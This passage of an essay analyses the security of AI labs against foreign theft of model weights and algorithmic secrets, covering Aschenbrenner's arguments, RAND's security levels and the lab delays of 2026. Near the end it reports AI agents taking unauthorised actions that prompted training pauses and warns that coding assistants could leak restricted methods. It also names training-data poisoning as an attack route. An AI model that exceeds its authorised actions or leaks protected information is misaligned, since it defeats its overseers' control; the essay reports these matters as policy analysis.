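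The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about weights. The code is voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. The theft of weights counts as such a breach even if nobody is injured.

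It is less clear whether the code covers stolen discussions. Its definition of weight theft extends to "associated assets" of a model, and detailed notes on how to train the model might qualify. But the thief must take the assets from "secure storage", which hardly describes a staff forum. The reporting duty also applies only if the involvement of the company's model led to the breach, directly or indirectly, and no model is known to have played a part in the 2023 breach. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a signatory's report to identify the model involved and analyse the outputs that led to the incident. These requirements are a poor fit for the hack of a messaging system, so OpenAI would probably have no duty to report it under the code.

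The public would not necessarily learn anything from an incident report. California exempts these reports from its public records law and, starting in 2027, will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. Under the EU code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Aschenbrenner, however, took his memo to the board, which is not an authority in that sense.

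## Should AI labs be locked down against foreign spies?

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his case for much stricter security in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. It forms a chapter called "Lock Down the Labs" in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought American companies might build AGI by about 2027, and that the superintelligence to follow, AI far more capable than people, would decide military competition between states. Readers who doubt that timetable can still accept parts of the argument, which rests on four premises:

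1. Foreign states will spy on AI labs in earnest. Intelligence agencies have already infiltrated an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection, and stolen 22 million US security clearance files. Once China's leaders grasp what AGI is worth, they will spend billions of dollars on stealing it.
2. The labs are easy targets. Thousands of people have access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers.
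3. Algorithmic secrets need guarding years before model weights do. Stealing GPT-4 would not help China much, but labs are already working out the methods they will use to build AGI.
4. Only a government can supply the strongest protection. Companies can't vet staff as intrusively as a government can, or threaten them with prison for leaking.

The first premise has held up well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence", and intelligence agencies exist to go after such tools.

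The second rests more on anecdote. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) went further than Aschenbrenner and said the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs. Lab insiders had told them that state actors were regularly stealing model weights. The insiders were anonymous, and a belief that spies are everywhere can spread through an industry without much evidence.

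Aschenbrenner also cited Ding, whom prosecutors had charged three months earlier, and said he had stolen "key AI code" to take back to China. But the charges concerned design documents and other infrastructure secrets. Aschenbrenner may have misread the indictment. The passage he quoted refers to "Google source files", which probably means the original documents, not source code. The case supports his point about how easily an insider can copy files, but it did not involve the algorithmic secrets he was most worried about.

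He wanted labs to start with measures they could take alone. Quantitative trading firms were his model, because they keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thought that only dozens of people at a lab needed the details of a given breakthrough, so the lab could vet them, separate them from other staff and watch them closely. As foreign spying intensified, labs and the government would move on to much harsher measures:

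- data centres with no outside connection, guarded like military bases, for running models as well as training them
- better hardware encryption and close scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain
- research only in SCIFs, the sealed facilities where US officials handle highly classified material
- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave
- sign-off by more than one person before anyone runs code
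- strict limits on outside software, and continual test attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body

### How much computing power are the secrets worth?

Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. Over two years, that compounds to a factor of about 10. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 chips and two years' worth of stolen methods could match one with 100,000 chips and the old methods.

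RAND's figure, a halving every eight months, gives nearly the same answer. It works out to a factor of about 2.8 in one year (2^1.5) and 8 in two. Aschenbrenner guessed that US export controls on Nvidia chips had raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, so on either figure a year of stolen secrets would roughly offset the effect of the controls.

But this is close to the most a thief could gain. The estimate assumes that the thief takes everything, has the chips, data and engineers to use it, and can make one lab's methods work on another lab's hardware. It also treats all progress as secret. RAND's rate covers 2012 to 2023, and Aschenbrenner himself noted that labs published everything until a couple of years before he wrote. So most of the gains behind that rate were available to anyone.

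The estimate depends most on the assumption that rivals would not find the same methods themselves. If a Chinese lab would have made half the progress on its own over those two years, measured in orders of magnitude, the theft would gain it a factor of about 3 rather than 10.

A factor of 10 also amounts to only about ten months of progress at the frontier. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms brings the total to about fifteenfold. The secrets are worth more to a country that can't buy the extra chips.

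### What would protection involve?

Aschenbrenner pointed readers to a RAND report on protecting model weights for a picture of security that could stop a state. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended that work to algorithmic secrets. They consulted 20 specialists, half at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely, and held longer interviews with eight experts. Participants rated which attackers could carry out each kind of attack and how well defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to see where a proposed level of security was too weak or too strong. The results are expert opinion, mostly from security specialists. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, which matters for judging how much the defences would disrupt that research.

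The team catalogued 44 attack routes, 38 of them from the earlier report on weights. Five of the six new ones work because people can see, hear or remember a secret: watching from outside a building, planting recording devices inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing facts out of an employee in conversation, and learning from former employees. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets somewhere less secure.

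Participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat, including bribery, extortion, seduction, getting a spy hired and coaxing information out of people who don't realise they are targets. The last of these makes Aschenbrenner's remark that a spy could learn secrets at San Francisco parties more plausible. Participants also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

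RAND's five insight security levels (ISLs) each match a stronger attacker, and each includes the protections of the levels below.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
| ISL2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
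| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments; staff screening and behavioural monitoring; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Isolated networks; shielded rooms; encryption between compartments |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's resources | Work only at approved secure sites; cleared staff; nobody working across the top compartments |

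The top two levels, ISL4 and ISL5, would change daily life at a lab. At ISL4, researchers could work remotely only from approved fixed locations and could not bring their own devices into secure areas. They would have to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, submit publications for review and take holidays, so that anything they were hiding might surface while they were away. The lab would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At ISL5, remote work on the protected secrets would end and some staff might live on site. The restrictions would apply even when systems were down.

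RAND's researchers set out what it would probably take to stop a given attacker, but they do not say that labs should adopt these levels. They describe ISL1 and ISL2 as ordinary good practice and think a company could reach ISL3 while still operating like a company. ISL4 and ISL5 might need government help. That supports a weaker version of Aschenbrenner's fourth premise, in which labs need the government to keep out the best spies but can do a great deal to stop other attackers on their own.

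### Would it slow research too much?

Aschenbrenner accepted that security would slow the labs down, but argued that the United States would clearly be better off with an advantage from research at 90% speed than with no advantage because China had stolen everything. He thought a lab that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors, but that the country would gain if every lab did so.

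The comparison overstates the benefit of security, because some secrets would stay safe without it and others would leak despite it. Suppose American labs would otherwise advance by one order of magnitude in two years, and security that stops every leak slows them to 0.9 orders of magnitude. They benefit if more than a tenth of their progress would otherwise have leaked. If security halved their speed, they would benefit only if more than half would otherwise have leaked. China's own discoveries make the trade-off worse. Aschenbrenner gave the 10% slowdown only as an illustration, and it looks optimistic for ISL5. Security would also hamper safety research, much of which requires broad access to the newest models.

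His second reply is better. He expected the government to impose a crackdown eventually, and thought labs would lose less time by tightening security in stages than by starting from nothing in a crisis. RAND's researchers agree that secure buildings and systems for vetting staff can take years to set up.

Some leading developers also no longer think that faster is always better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He still opposes a halt, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A developer who wants both to slow down and to stay ahead of China has more reason to want good security, because a theft could take away the time that the slowdown was meant to give safety work.

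### Foreign researchers

By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The government might be unable to complete background checks on many of them. Others would refuse the conditions of a locked-down lab. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

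Sella Nevo, an author of both RAND reports, replied that the strictest rules would affect only small groups, because most lab staff don't need direct access to a leading model's weights. This is a good answer for weights but doesn't apply well to algorithmic secrets. Nevo and his co-authors wrote in 2026 that protecting knowledge held in people, conversations and documents would require broader restrictions on daily work.

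Harris and Harris treat the large number of Chinese nationals in American labs as an insider threat, and say the same of US citizens with family or financial ties to China. The risk is real, because Beijing does put pressure on people through such ties. But a rule based on nationality would miss an American who sells secrets, and it would turn away honest researchers, some of whom would take their knowledge to Chinese labs. Aschenbrenner asked for vetting, not a ban on foreigners, but his plan would still exclude many of them because the US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens.

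A fairer approach is to treat every employee as a possible risk, as the NSA did after Edward Snowden's leaks. It monitored all staff for unusual behaviour and required two people to approve sensitive actions. The government has also used the blunter approach of excluding people by nationality. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the think tank CFR.

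### Don't the secrets spread anyway?

A lab that keeps out spies can still lose its methods in other ways. Aschenbrenner had heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. Researchers also publish their work, and customers can study the products. A competitor can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, without any access to the lab that built the original.

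Aschenbrenner answered that leading labs had largely stopped publishing, and that a rival who learns the basic idea still lacks the details that make it work. He also cited the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept his graphite measurements secret. German scientists then made a mistake about graphite that his figures would have corrected, and by Aschenbrenner's account this led their programme to take the wrong approach.

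The analogy fits some secrets better than others. Nobody could have learned Fermi's measurement by buying a product. A subtle training trick may be just as hard to detect from outside, and keeping it quiet could preserve an advantage for years. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as one that outsiders easily notice and copy. Labs would do better to guard the details that outsiders can't see than to try to hide everything.

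### Could secure labs become too powerful?

The forum post *Hot Take* argues that better security could be harmful because it would make the race to AGI fiercer. Companies would have little reason to race if anyone could steal a trained model, since nobody would profit much from training one. But if theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else. The post admits that investors don't behave as this theory predicts, since OpenAI had just raised $40 billion despite the risk of theft. It also leaves out misuse by whoever steals the model, which it accepts would strengthen the case for security.

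Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion about racing. He argued that a lead of a year or two would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe, whereas theft could cut the lead to a month or two and leave no time for caution. His argument assumes that the leader would use the time for safety. Theft would also probably not spread power widely, since the most likely beneficiaries are states with good intelligence services.

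Concentrated power is still a serious worry, because security measures that keep spies out also keep the public from seeing what a lab is doing. Harris and Harris want strict security, but they also call for controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. Without some oversight of this kind, the public would have to trust whoever runs the lab.

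### Did the breakthroughs leak?

Aschenbrenner forecast that American labs would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months and promptly leak them to China. That period ended in June 2026. Ding's theft and the OpenAI breach took place by 2023, and the weight thefts that insiders described to Harris and Harris also came before the forecast, so none of them supports it. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage, but the judge threw out those counts for lack of evidence that he meant to help the Chinese state when he took the files. Nobody has publicly tied the OpenAI hacker to any government. But a successful theft could stay hidden for years, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that Aschenbrenner was wrong.

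China's progress is more informative. Aschenbrenner expected the next advances to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and from AI-generated training data. He thought that without the American breakthroughs, Chinese labs would be stuck when they ran out of text to train on. In January 2025, seven months after he wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a reasoning model it had trained with reinforcement learning.

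Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1 and an earlier model rivalled leading American models on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The savings may be smaller than they look. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the earlier model's final training run, and analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million. The RAND team credit the results partly to new algorithms and distillation. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's reasoning model, o1.

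Aschenbrenner correctly predicted which methods would matter and that China would soon have them. But DeepSeek did not need a spy inside an American lab to learn that reasoning models worked, and if it did use o1's outputs, a SCIF would not have stopped it. China had also not overtaken the United States by the autumn of 2026, when Amodei still wrote of "the United States' lead in AI". Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decisive leak remains unproven, and his belief that secrecy could keep Chinese labs stuck looks doubtful.

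### What have the labs changed?

Harris and Harris found that most leading American labs improved their security somewhat in the year after March 2024, but not enough to keep ahead of Chinese operations. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and Anthropic paused some for several weeks. Both were responding to AI agents that had taken unauthorised actions, not to theft. The two problems overlap because an AI agent with broad access to a lab's systems can leak secrets much as an employee can. RAND's researchers warn that a coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase might reveal a restricted method to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

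On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, partly to protect against theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company would use the time to "improve the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said the company made the decision out of a wish "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", not because of a particular incident, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

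The delay shows that a leading lab will give up some speed for security, which Aschenbrenner had accused the labs of refusing to do. Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of work, since its smaller-scale research continues and Rojas reports that Amodei expects the company to make up part of the time. The stated aim of the security work is to protect model weights, whereas Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets were the more urgent problem.

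Another of Anthropic's safety measures could make secrets harder to keep. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company has given outside evaluators, including the testing group METR and the consultancy Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models. The evaluators can check whether Anthropic keeps its promises, which would reduce the danger of unaccountable power, but they could also leak its secrets. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.
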